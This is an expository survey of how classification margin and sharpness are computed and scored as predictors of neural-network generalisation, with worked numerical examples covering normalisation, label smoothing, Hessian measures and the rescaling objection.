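# Classification margin and sharpness as predictors of held-out accuracy

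## What margin, sharpness and held-out accuracy measure

Researchers compute classification margin and sharpness from a trained classifier and its training data to try to predict held-out accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on examples it has not seen. Margin measures how far the training examples are from a change in predicted class. Sharpness measures how fast the training loss rises when the classifier's weights are perturbed. Large experiments have given conflicting results on whether either is a good predictor, partly because studies predict different things and score the predictions differently.

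### Classifiers, logits and training loss

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Much of the evidence on margin and sharpness comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs or trucks. Almost all the classifiers studied are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights. The last layer gives each class a raw score, its *logit*, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

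Suppose an image belongs to the first of three classes and its logits are 5, 3 and 1. The prediction is right, but right or wrong is too coarse a signal for training, so classifiers are usually trained with the *cross-entropy* loss. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total turns the logits into probabilities (here 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, about 0.14. Training adjusts the weights, a small batch of examples at a time, to reduce the training loss, which is the average of this loss over the training set.

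Doubling every logit, to 10, 6 and 2, leaves the predicted class unchanged but lowers the loss to about 0.02. A network can therefore keep lowering its training loss just by scaling up its logits, without changing any prediction. This causes problems for both margin and sharpness.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network classifies correctly, and held-out accuracy is the same share among examples kept out of training. The *generalisation gap* is training accuracy minus held-out accuracy. Strictly, the quantity of interest is the error rate over the whole population the data come from. Nobody can observe that rate, but held-out examples give an estimate of it.

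### Why training accuracy stops being informative

Classical learning theory gives good reason to trust training accuracy under certain conditions. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if a learning algorithm picks from a sufficiently limited set of candidate classifiers, and new examples come from the same source as the training examples, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every candidate at once. The guarantee weakens as the set of candidates grows more flexible. An extreme case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set and gives a new example the label of the closest stored one. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses this classifier to motivate held-out data, because its training error is zero on almost any data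 while its true error is usually higher.

Neural networks can fit arbitrary labels much more easily than many people had assumed. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. A small version of Inception, an image network with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without being tuned for the task.

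*Interpolation* is the state in which a model classifies every training example correctly. Training accuracy is then 100%, so it cannot distinguish between models that interpolate. Both Inception runs used the same architecture, number of weights, optimiser and optimiser settings, so the 76-point difference in their accuracy on the test images must involve the data and the particular weights that training found. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, and that informative ones have to include margins, norms, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm.

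Networks that fit the true labels perfectly also vary widely in test accuracy. In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network interpolated the true labels but scored only 52.39% on the test set. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) assembled a collection of trained networks for a contest. They found pairs with the same architecture and regularisation, both at 100% training accuracy, whose test accuracies differed by as much as 20 points. The networks in these pairs differed only in optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

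Suppose the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of examples. An interpolating classifier has a training error of zero and a true error of at least q, so the gap between them is at least q however much data it trains on. Sterkenburg and his co-authors use this to argue that the classical guarantees become empty for such models. They are also sceptical of newer explanations based on properties of one trained model, such as small weights. The classical theorems concern a whole set of candidate classifiers, and they know of no theorem that ties the properties of a single model to good generalisation in the same way. They note, however, that the random-label result does not by itself rule out bounds built on the margins a network achieves on its data.

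### Margin and sharpness in outline

The margin of a training example is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the model's predicted class changes. If correctly classified training examples lie far from any boundary, the model will probably classify a new example near one of them correctly too. This distance is hard to compute for a neural network, so many studies use the *logit margin*, the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the logit margin is 5 − 3 = 2 when the first class is correct and 3 − 5 = −2 when the second is. A negative logit margin means the model misclassified the example.

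The word is slippery. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, point out that authors use "margin" for a difference between outputs, a distance in the space of inputs and a distance in the representation at a hidden layer, often without marking the switch. Each training example also has its own margin, so a study must choose some summary of the whole margin distribution. And margins inflate: doubling the logits in the example turns a margin of 2 into 4 and improves nothing. Hence the normalised margin, which divides by some measure of the network's scale. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, give a striking illustration with three networks, all close to 100% training accuracy, whose test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The better the network did on the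 test set, the further its normalised margins at the hidden layers shifted towards large values. (The worst of the three had trained on data with 20% corrupted labels, which makes the contrast easier to see than it would be among ordinary models.)

Sharpness measures how much a trained network's training loss rises after a small change to its weights. Suppose two networks both reach a training loss of 0.01, and a small change to the weights raises one to 0.03 and the other to 0.90. Their sharpness is then 0.02 and 0.89. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives an intuition for why this might matter. New data slightly shift the loss as a function of the weights, so a network with low sharpness would still have a low loss, while the loss of a sharper one might be much higher. This assumes that the shift between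 training and test data resembles a small movement of the weights, which the paper later questions.

Sharpness also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but changes how much a weight perturbation of fixed size raises the loss. Magnitude-aware sharpness removes this particular problem by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size.

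In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) also ask whether a measure stabilises once the classifier does. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, which summarises the size of the weights along every route through the network. With the Adam optimiser, the norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 and kept rising after training accuracy reached 100%. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, it slowly fell. Test error stayed on a similar scale in both runs. The norm still drifted when divided by the margin, and Zhang and Louis suspect that the inflation of logits described above is the cause.

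### Why predict without held-out data

Researchers usually define a *generalisation measure* in a way that excludes held-out data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) write in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that such a measure may depend on the trained model, the optimiser and the training data, but should have no access to a validation set. One reason is that held-out accuracy shows which of two networks does better but not why, whereas a property of the weights that reliably went with good performance would at least be a clue. The organisers of the 2020 contest also had practical uses in mind, such as choosing among models, including in automated searches over many architectures, and working with labelled data so scarce that setting some aside is a real loss. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) add in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional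 Sharpness* that a test set can mislead because it may contain wrong labels, miss a shift in the data, or fail to trigger a backdoor planted in the model.

A method can predict generalisation without explaining it. Mouton and his co-authors describe one that measures a network's accuracy on artificial test images made by a pretrained image generator. It predicts generalisation very well, but it doesn't link a network's performance to any property of the network.

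The obvious alternative to margin and sharpness for choosing among models is a validation set, which is labelled data not used to fit the weights. The standard procedure, set out in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), uses the training set for learning, the validation set for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training) and the test set once, at the end. When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation splits them into k parts, trains k times with a different part left out each time, and averages the results, which takes k times the computation. There is always a trade-off between data for validation and data for training. The 2025 textbook describes the two extremes, in which keeping one example for validation makes the estimate nearly worthless and keeping all but one leaves almost nothing to learn from.

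A validation set is hard to beat because it measures held-out accuracy directly, with an error that is easy to calculate. For a model with 90% accuracy, 1,000 validation examples give a standard error of about one percentage point, and 10,000 give about 0.3. That is usually precise enough to choose between models five points apart, but it may not be for models half a point apart. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the model that does best on validation data also does best on test data. Validation can also fail badly when the model will face a different kind of data. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) compares validation with crude rules of thumb, and on one dataset, Hydrophobic Core, the rule "take the smallest model" beat validation on all three metrics. The rule did not win because smaller models were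 better, since both methods picked the same width and the model that did best in deployment was typically four times as wide. A heuristic, including a margin or sharpness measure, can therefore beat validation in a given setting without having detected anything about generalisation.

### Scoring a predictor

Most studies ask whether a measure puts models in the right order, and the usual score is Kendall's tau. Here are four invented models.

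| Model | Sharpness | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| B | 0.2 | 100% | 91% | 9 points |
| C | 0.4 | 100% | 93% | 7 points |
| D | 0.8 | 100% | 88% | 12 points |

Four models make six pairs. In five of them the sharper model has the larger gap, as the theory of flat basins predicts. In the sixth pair, B and C, C is sharper but has the smaller gap. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means that one reverses the other, and unrelated orders give values around 0. A large margin should go with a small gap, so studies often rank models by the inverse of the margin so that a positive tau is still the good result.

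Kendall's tau can be high even when sharpness is unrelated to the generalization gap among networks of equal depth, because a change of depth may affect both. Some studies therefore prefer the granulated Kendall score, which compares only models that differ in a single hyperparameter.

R-squared suits studies that predict the size of the gap as well as the order. It is one minus the ratio of the predictor's summed squared errors to those of always guessing the average gap, so a perfect predictor scores 1 and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. R-squared can be negative on networks not used to fit the predictor. The 2018 study by Jiang and colleagues used such networks, fitting the predictor on nine tenths of the networks and computing R-squared on the remaining tenth.

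### The gap and held-out accuracy are different targets

Sharpness orders the four models in the table fairly well by gap, but it is misleading as a predictor of held-out error. The held-out errors are 14, 9, 7 and 12 points, and the sharper model has the higher error in only two of the six pairs, so tau is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. Model A accounts for the difference. It has the smallest gap of the four because it fits its training data poorly, and it also has the highest held-out error. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random scores 10% on both the CIFAR-10 training set and the test set, so its gap is zero.

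If A had reached 100% training accuracy with the same gap of 4 points, its held-out accuracy would be 96% and the two orders would agree exactly. When all models have the same training accuracy, ranking them by gap and by held-out accuracy gives the same order; otherwise the orders can differ. Mouton and his co-authors call the two rankings "essentially equivalent" for the contest networks, because the organisers had trained all of them to about the same, near-zero training loss. In their 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01, which put nearly all of them above 99% training accuracy. They did this because, with a fixed number of epochs, one could predict the gap from the training loss alone.

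Large modern models often do not reach zero training error. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, and noted that people seldom train such models that far because there is no practical need. They correlated sharpness with test error in their main results and with the gap between training and test error in an appendix. The trends were similar, so the choice between the two made little difference in that case, but it may matter in others.

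Some studies instead use the gap in loss as the target. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as test loss minus training loss. This is closer to what training minimises, but it depends on confidence as well as correctness. If the earlier logits of 5, 3 and 1 belong to a test image whose true class is the second, the network misclassifies it with a loss of about 2.14. Doubling the logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the loss to about 4.02. If that happens across a test set, the loss gap can widen considerably while held-out accuracy stays the same.

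## How the margin of a trained classifier is computed

The logit margin is the easiest version to compute, since it takes only one run of the network over the training images and one subtraction per image. But it only measures the winning logit's lead, and two images with the same lead can lie at very different distances from the decision boundary. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that if every training image is at least a distance γ from the boundary, no change smaller than γ can alter an image's predicted class. A logit margin of γ does not guarantee this.

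### Distance to the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary between two classes is exactly the lead of one logit over the other, divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. This holds because each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the lead changes at a steady rate as the input moves in a straight line. For example, suppose the input is (4, 0.5) and the two logits are 3 times the first value and 4 times the second. The logits are 12 and 2, a lead of 10. The weights differ by (3, −4), a vector of length 5, so the lead shrinks by at most 5 for each unit the input moves, and the boundary is 10/5 = 2 units away. Moving 2 units in the steepest direction leads to (2.8, 2.1), where both logits are 8.4. Support vector machines, the classic margin-based classifiers, choose their weights to make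 the smallest such distance in the training set as large as possible.

A neural network has curved boundaries, and the lead changes at a different rate at every point. The exact distance is still simple to define. It is the length of the smallest change δ to the input x that makes two logits equal, fᵢ(x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ). Finding that δ is intractable for a deep network, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the network as if it were linear close to x. The gradient ∇fᵢ(x) lists how fast logit i rises as each input value rises, and it takes the place of the weights. The first-order distance is

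(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖

where i is the correct class, j is a competing class and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A lead of 2 and a gradient difference of length 4 give a distance of 0.5. For a linear classifier the gradients are the weights, and the formula returns the exact answer. Other notions of distance fit too. To measure the largest change to any single pixel, for instance, one divides by the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead of their Euclidean length.

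In their 2018 study, Jiang and colleagues took j to be the wrong class with the largest logit. That class doesn't always have the nearest boundary. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, suppose the gradient difference has length 4 for the second class and 10 for the third. The distances are then 2/4 = 0.5 and 4/10 = 0.4, so the third class is closer despite its smaller logit. Checking every class takes a separate gradient for each, which requires little compute with ten classes but a lot with a thousand. Elsayed and colleagues, who built the distance into the training loss, used all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet. Their training took about 20% to 60% longer than training with cross-entropy. Measuring the distance once, after training, takes far less compute. For a single wrong class, it needs one forward and one backward pass per batch of images.

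Mouton (2024) points out in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that the first-order estimate can be poor where the boundary curves sharply, and reviews slower alternatives. DeepFool, an algorithm designed to find small changes that fool a network, takes a step towards the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients there and repeats until the prediction changes. A general-purpose optimiser can solve the exact problem more precisely, but needs a lot of computation for inputs as large as images. Some authors search along ten random directions, or along the line to another training image. Such a search can overestimate the margin but not underestimate it, because the distance to the boundary along any one direction is at least as long as the shortest distance. A more precise margin isn't necessarily a better predictor. In the 2023 tests by Mouton and colleagues,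 ordinary input margins ranked networks worse when DeepFool replaced the first-order formula.

### Distances at hidden layers

The same formula applies at hidden layers. Jiang and colleagues observe that any hidden layer splits a network in two, with the earlier layers extracting features and the later layers classifying them. One can therefore replace the image x with its representation at that layer, the list of numbers the layer outputs, and take the gradients with respect to those numbers. The rest of the network after the last hidden layer is usually linear, so the formula is again exact there for each pair of classes. A single backward pass gives the gradients at every layer, so using several layers takes little more computation than using one.

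Choosing which layers to measure is difficult. Jiang and colleagues used the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers, to get the same number of measurements from shallow and deep networks. The winners of the 2020 contest averaged over all layers, and a later group used only the first or only the last. Mouton and colleagues found that the choice changed the results a lot from one set of networks to the next, and they know of no method for picking the best layer in advance.

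### Rescaling and how to undo it

The rescalings that inflate logits and distort sharpness also affect margins. The first multiplies the whole last layer by 10. The second multiplies a hidden layer's weights and constants by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10. It leaves the logits unchanged in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. The table shows how each change affects a training example that starts with a lead of 2 and a gradient difference of 4 at some hidden layer.

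| Network | Logit margin | Length of gradient difference | Distance at hidden layer | Root of total variance | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Last layer × 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Hidden layer × 10, next layer ÷ 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

All three networks predict the same class for every possible image. Scaling the last layer increases the logit margin but not the distance to the decision boundary, because the margin and its gradients grow by the same factor. Scaling the hidden layer leaves the logits unchanged but spreads the representation out by a factor of ten, so the boundary is ten times further away when measured at that layer. Neither change affects the distance measured at the input.

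Jiang and colleagues introduced the correction shown in the last two columns. They record the layer's outputs for all training examples, compute the variance of each output separately, add up the variances and take the square root. This number grows in proportion to the representation, so dividing the distance by it cancels the rescaling and gives 0.25 for both networks (0.5/2 and 5/20). Without the square root, the results would be 0.5/4 = 0.125 for the original network and 5/400 = 0.0125 for the rescaled one.

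Without normalization, hidden distances from different networks are hardly comparable, since one network's outputs may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100. Mouton considers dividing by the variance only a partial solution, because layers also differ in how many outputs they have. The total variance also includes both the spread within classes and the separation between them, so a layer that pushes the classes apart increases the divisor along with the distance. A group led by Chuang proposed a divisor that accounts for the clustering, which according to Mouton brought slight improvements in only some cases.

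*Distribution of Classification Margins* (Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues, 2021) divides logit margins by a different quantity, the product of the layer norms, where a layer's norm is a single number for the size of its weights. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying any layer's weights by 10 multiplies both the logits and the product by 10, so the ratio stays the same. For example, if three layers have norms 2, 5 and 4, the product is 40, and a logit margin of 2 becomes 2/40 = 0.05. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 gives 20/400, which is also 0.05. A theoretical bound on test error motivates this choice of divisor.

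The product is harder to apply to modern architectures. Batch normalisation standardises a layer's outputs, which cancels any rescaling of that layer, so the layer's norm no longer affects the logits. For networks that use it, Banburski and colleagues instead multiply the norms of the batch-normalisation layers and the final layer. Residual networks have connections that skip over layers, and Jiang and colleagues left the norm-based measure out of their results for these networks because it wasn't clear how to apply it properly.

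*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes a cruder ratio, the combined norm of all the weights divided by a low percentile of the margins. Rescaling a layer can improve this ratio without changing the classifier's predictions. With the same three layers, the combined norm is √(4 + 25 + 16), about 6.7, and dividing it by a margin of 2 gives 3.4. Multiplying the last layer by 10 raises the combined norm to about 40.4 and the margin to 20, so the ratio falls to 2.0, a 40% improvement.

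### Constrained margins

A distance measured at the input needs no divisor, because all the networks in a comparison receive the same images on the same scale. But the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images don't vary. Mouton and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose border pixels are black in every training image. The smallest change that alters a network's prediction may well brighten a few of those pixels, but ordinary test digits don't differ from the training digits in that way.

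Their remedy is to search for the boundary only in directions along which the training images vary a lot. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds these directions and ranks them by the variance they account for. Mouton and colleagues keep the first few, between 3 and 8 depending on the dataset. For CIFAR-10 they keep 5, although each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The first-order formula changes in one place:

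(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))‖

Here P discards the part of the gradient difference that lies outside the chosen directions. If the full gradient difference has length 4 and the part that P keeps has length 0.25, a lead of 2 gives an estimated distance of 8 instead of 0.5. The constrained estimate is never shorter than the unconstrained one.

To refine the estimate they run a modified DeepFool:

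1. Compute the lead and the reduced gradient difference for every wrong class at the current point.
2. Pick the class with the smallest estimated distance and move a quarter of the way to its boundary, staying within the chosen directions.
3. Reset any pixel that has left the range of valid values.
4. Repeat until the distance changes by less than 0.01, the two logits stop getting closer to a tie, or 100 steps have passed.

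The measure for a network is the mean of these distances over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. Computing it took one to two minutes per network on an Nvidia A30 graphics card, and 500 to 1,000 images would probably have been enough. Running DeepFool at hidden layers takes much more computation because their representations can have so many dimensions. The 2023 paper calls it infeasible, though Mouton's thesis a year later includes a comparison of that kind.

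Principal component analysis ignores the class labels. A small detail that separates two classes, such as the shape of an ear, may account for little of the variation between images and so be left out of the search. The method also assumes that the important variation around each image lies in the same few straight directions, which is at best roughly true of photographs.

### The generalization interval

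*Neural Expansion* (2026), a paper written mainly at Florida State University, defines the *generalization interval* as the distance one can move from an input in a given direction before the correct class no longer has the highest score. The ordinary input margin is the smallest generalization interval over all directions, so the intervals include the margin and add information about every other direction.

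The paper also derives a lower bound of (q − e)/s on the interval, where q is the logit margin, s is the combined rate at which the logits change along the direction, and e is a limit on the error of the linear approximation. This resembles the first-order distance, except that s is the sensitivity along the chosen direction instead of the steepest one. With q = 2 and e = 0, the interval is at least 0.5 along a direction with s = 4 and at least 200 along one with s = 0.01. Most directions have low sensitivity. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, only about 10 to 15 of the 3,072 input directions had a substantial effect on the last hidden layer.

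An average over directions can therefore move the opposite way from the margin. In a small network trained on MNIST, the average interval rose from about 7 after one epoch (one pass through the training data) to 11.5 after 50, while the intervals in the most sensitive directions shrank. The ordinary margin depends only on those directions. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between the average interval and test accuracy over the course of training. But nearly anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with test accuracy within a single run, so this is weak evidence that the average interval helps in choosing between finished networks.

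The paper measures an interval by moving from one image towards another in small steps and checking the prediction at each. A value above 1 means the prediction stays the same all the way to the second image. This is slow. On an Nvidia A5000, 6,000 pairs of MNIST images took 30 minutes with a simple network, and 100 pairs of larger photographs took almost two hours with a vision transformer (an image network built on the architecture of language models). The paper lists the computation needed for large inputs among its limitations.

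### From thousands of margins to one number

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each network has 50,000 margins. Classical theory uses only the smallest and ignores the other 49,999. Suppose network P has one margin of 0.01, perhaps from a mislabelled photograph, and 49,999 margins of 1, while every margin of network Q is 0.1. Q's minimum margin is ten times P's, but P is better by almost any other summary. Jiang and colleagues call the minimum brittle for this reason, and Zhang and Louis also interpret the earlier experiments as favouring use of the whole distribution.

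The 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the margins fall below, is a common compromise. It still describes the hardest examples, but a few bad labels can't determine it. It doesn't depend on how small the margins below it are or how large the ones above it are. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* uses its inverse and limits how large the inverse can get when the margin is close to zero.

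Means and medians describe the typical example and largely hide the small margins. Banburski and colleagues sort the margins from smallest to largest, plot them as a curve and measure the area under it. Without a cutoff, that area is the sum of the margins, so it ranks networks with the same training set in the same order as the mean. They also count the examples whose margins are within 0.01 of the smallest. The distribution of the smallest margins seems informative. They trained one network on true labels and one on random labels, took the 100 smallest margins of each and divided the range into ten equal bins. The lowest bin held 1 example for the true labels and 14 for the random ones. This is only one pair of networks, and an extreme one.

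Jiang and colleagues keep more of the distribution. For each layer, they record the median, the two quartiles and two "fences", which are the most extreme margins that the usual box-plot rule doesn't count as outliers. With four layers, this gives 20 numbers, which they combine into a single prediction using a regression fitted to other networks whose generalization gaps are known. Unlike a mean or a percentile, this method therefore needs held-out data for a whole collection of similar networks before it can score a new one.

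Jiang and colleagues also found it better to take the logarithm of each of the 20 numbers first. On a log scale, an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 1 to 2, so differences among small margins get more weight. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the margins. Misclassified examples have negative margins, and negative numbers have no logarithm, which is one reason the researchers drop every misclassified training example.

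Dropping misclassified examples, which have negative margins, is harmless when training accuracy is 100%. Otherwise it can make a worse fit look better. For example, one network might classify every training example correctly, with margins of 0.2 on the hard half and 1 on the easy half, while a second gets the hard half wrong and has margins of 1 on the rest. The mean margin over correctly classified examples is then 0.6 for the first network and 1 for the second. The collection that Jiang and colleagues built included networks with reduced training accuracy, because they used heavy regularisation to produce small generalisation gaps. In an appendix they kept the negative margins and did not take logarithms. That made test accuracy much easier to predict than the generalisation gap for residual networks on CIFAR-10, with a held-out R-squared of 0.96 against 0.61, but there was little difference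 elsewhere.

### How the training objective sets the scale

Raw logit margins are especially misleading when comparing networks trained with different objectives. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an example with logit margin m is log(1 + e^−m), which is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing the margin up, but with less and less force, as *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes. Once a network fits its training data, the size of its logits partly reflects how long training continued.

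Label smoothing is a common variant that gives the correct class a target probability slightly below 1, such as 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes. The optimal lead of the correct logit over the others is then finite. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives it as log((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε), where K is the number of classes and ε is the total target probability of the wrong ones. For ε = 0.1, this is about 4.4 with ten classes and 9.1 with a thousand. On ImageNet's validation images, the paper compared two versions of ResNet-50, trained with and without smoothing. With smoothing, the measured leads centred on the theoretical value and had fewer extremes.

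*MaxSup* (2025) derives why this happens. Label smoothing is the same as adding a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy, equal to a constant times the correct logit's lead over the average logit. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 and a constant of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2. Cross-entropy pushes the lead up more weakly as it grows, while the penalty pushes it down with constant force, so the lead settles where the two balance.

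Squared loss fixes the scale of the outputs by training each one to match a set number, for example 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Banburski and colleagues point out that a network that fits the data perfectly under this loss reproduces the targets exactly, whereas the minimum of an exponential-type loss such as cross-entropy lies at infinity. With targets of 1 and 0, every training example in a perfectly fitted network has a logit margin of exactly 1, so the minimum, the mean and every percentile are also 1, whether or not the network does well on new images. Ranking networks trained with different losses by raw logit margin would mostly sort them by loss function.

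Normalising removes differences of scale, but the training objective also affects where the boundary goes. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses linear classifiers with two classes. If a linear boundary can separate the training data, training with plain cross-entropy moves towards the boundary that maximises the distance to the nearest training point, as a support vector machine does. With an added penalty on the logits, such as label smoothing, training instead clusters the logits as tightly as it can around a finite target. For Gaussian data, this leads to a different boundary, Fisher's linear discriminant.

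The penalised classifier can never have a larger minimum normalised margin than the unpenalised one, which has the largest possible. Beck and colleagues also study a simple model in which one input direction reveals the class without noise and all the others are pure noise. When the numbers of input dimensions and training examples are both large, plain cross-entropy needs at least twice as many examples as dimensions to find the right direction, while the penalised version needs only as many examples as dimensions. When the number of examples is between one and two times the number of dimensions, the unpenalised classifier has the larger minimum margin but is less accurate on new data.

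## How sharpness is computed

A margin is how far an input can move before the prediction changes. Computing sharpness involves moving the weights while keeping the training inputs fixed. Definitions of sharpness differ in how far the weights move, in which directions and in what units, and these choices can change how the same networks are ranked.

### Worst-case and expected sharpness

*Worst-case sharpness* is the largest rise in training loss that any weight change of limited size can cause:

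max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all changes δ of length at most ρ

Here L is the training loss, w is the list of all weights, and ρ is the radius of the ball to search. *Expected sharpness* is the average rise in L when every weight receives random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ.

The same ρ gives perturbations of very different sizes under the two definitions. In a network with a million weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight moves the weights a total distance of about 10, while a worst-case search with ρ = 0.01 moves them at most 0.01. The two definitions also respond to different features of the loss, because random noise spreads over all directions while a worst-case search follows the steep ones. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that the loss around sharp solutions rose steeply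 in only about 5% of directions.

"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" introduced an early and influential measure of worst-case sharpness, which searches a box around the trained weights instead of a ball. Each weight w may change by up to ε(|w| + 1), with ε set to 0.001 or 0.0005. The score is the largest rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 scores 100 × 0.02/1.01, or about 2. The paper also repeats the search within the space spanned by 100 random directions, in case the full search found high loss only in a tiny region.

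Some later studies search for the worst perturbation separately for each small batch of training examples and average the results. This gives a higher value than one search over all the examples, because each batch gets the perturbation that is worst for it. Andriushchenko and colleagues used batches of 256.

### The Hessian, its trace and its top eigenvalue

The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and column per weight. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of the loss in weight i changes as weight j changes. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the Hessian alone determines how much the loss rises for small weight changes.

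The Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, has a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue. At a minimum of the loss, moving a short distance ρ along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λρ²/2. The *top eigenvalue* is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues. For a small radius ρ, worst-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times the top eigenvalue, and expected sharpness is about ρ²/2 times the trace.

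The top eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian can rank networks differently by sharpness. If one network has a single eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of zero, and another has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, the first has the larger top eigenvalue (100 against 1) but the second has the larger trace (1,000 against 100).

Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, at a point where the loss still has a slope. For a small radius ρ, worst-case sharpness is then roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. Expected sharpness has no such term, because a random step uphill is as likely as the same step downhill. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that worst-case sharpness with a small radius measures different things depending on how closely the network has fitted its training data.

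### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that one can change most measures of sharpness at will without changing what the network computes. A model with two weights is enough to see why. Let its output be w₁·w₂·x, and train it on one example with input 1 and target 1, using half the squared error as the loss:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

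Any two weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly. The Hessian there has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²) and eigenvalues w₁² + w₂² and 0. The top eigenvalue is 2 at the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Both models output x for every input x, so they do equally well on any test set, but the second is about fifty times as sharp.

A ball of fixed size gives the same result. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case rise in loss is 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). At the second point, a step of 0.1 can bring w₂ to zero, and the model then outputs 0 for every input. In their general proof, Dinh and colleagues similarly shrink one layer until the ball around the weights includes a network with that layer set to zero, whose output is constant.

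For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh et al. (2017) prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose top eigenvalue, and therefore trace, is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so ignoring the few largest doesn't help. The oldest definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays almost constant, also fails because it can be infinite for every minimum. In a model with two weights whose minima lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, for example, this region is a strip along the curve that gets narrower but never ends, and its area is infinite. They could not find a similar problem for Keskar's search within random directions.

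Dinh and colleagues prove that such sharp equivalents exist, but not that training finds them. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours (1, 1), where the sum is 2, over (10, 0.1), where it is 100.01. Cheng and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay may keep the layers balanced and so limit the problem in practice. But different training settings can leave networks balanced to different degrees, so a difference in sharpness between them may be partly due to scale.

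### Magnitude-aware sharpness

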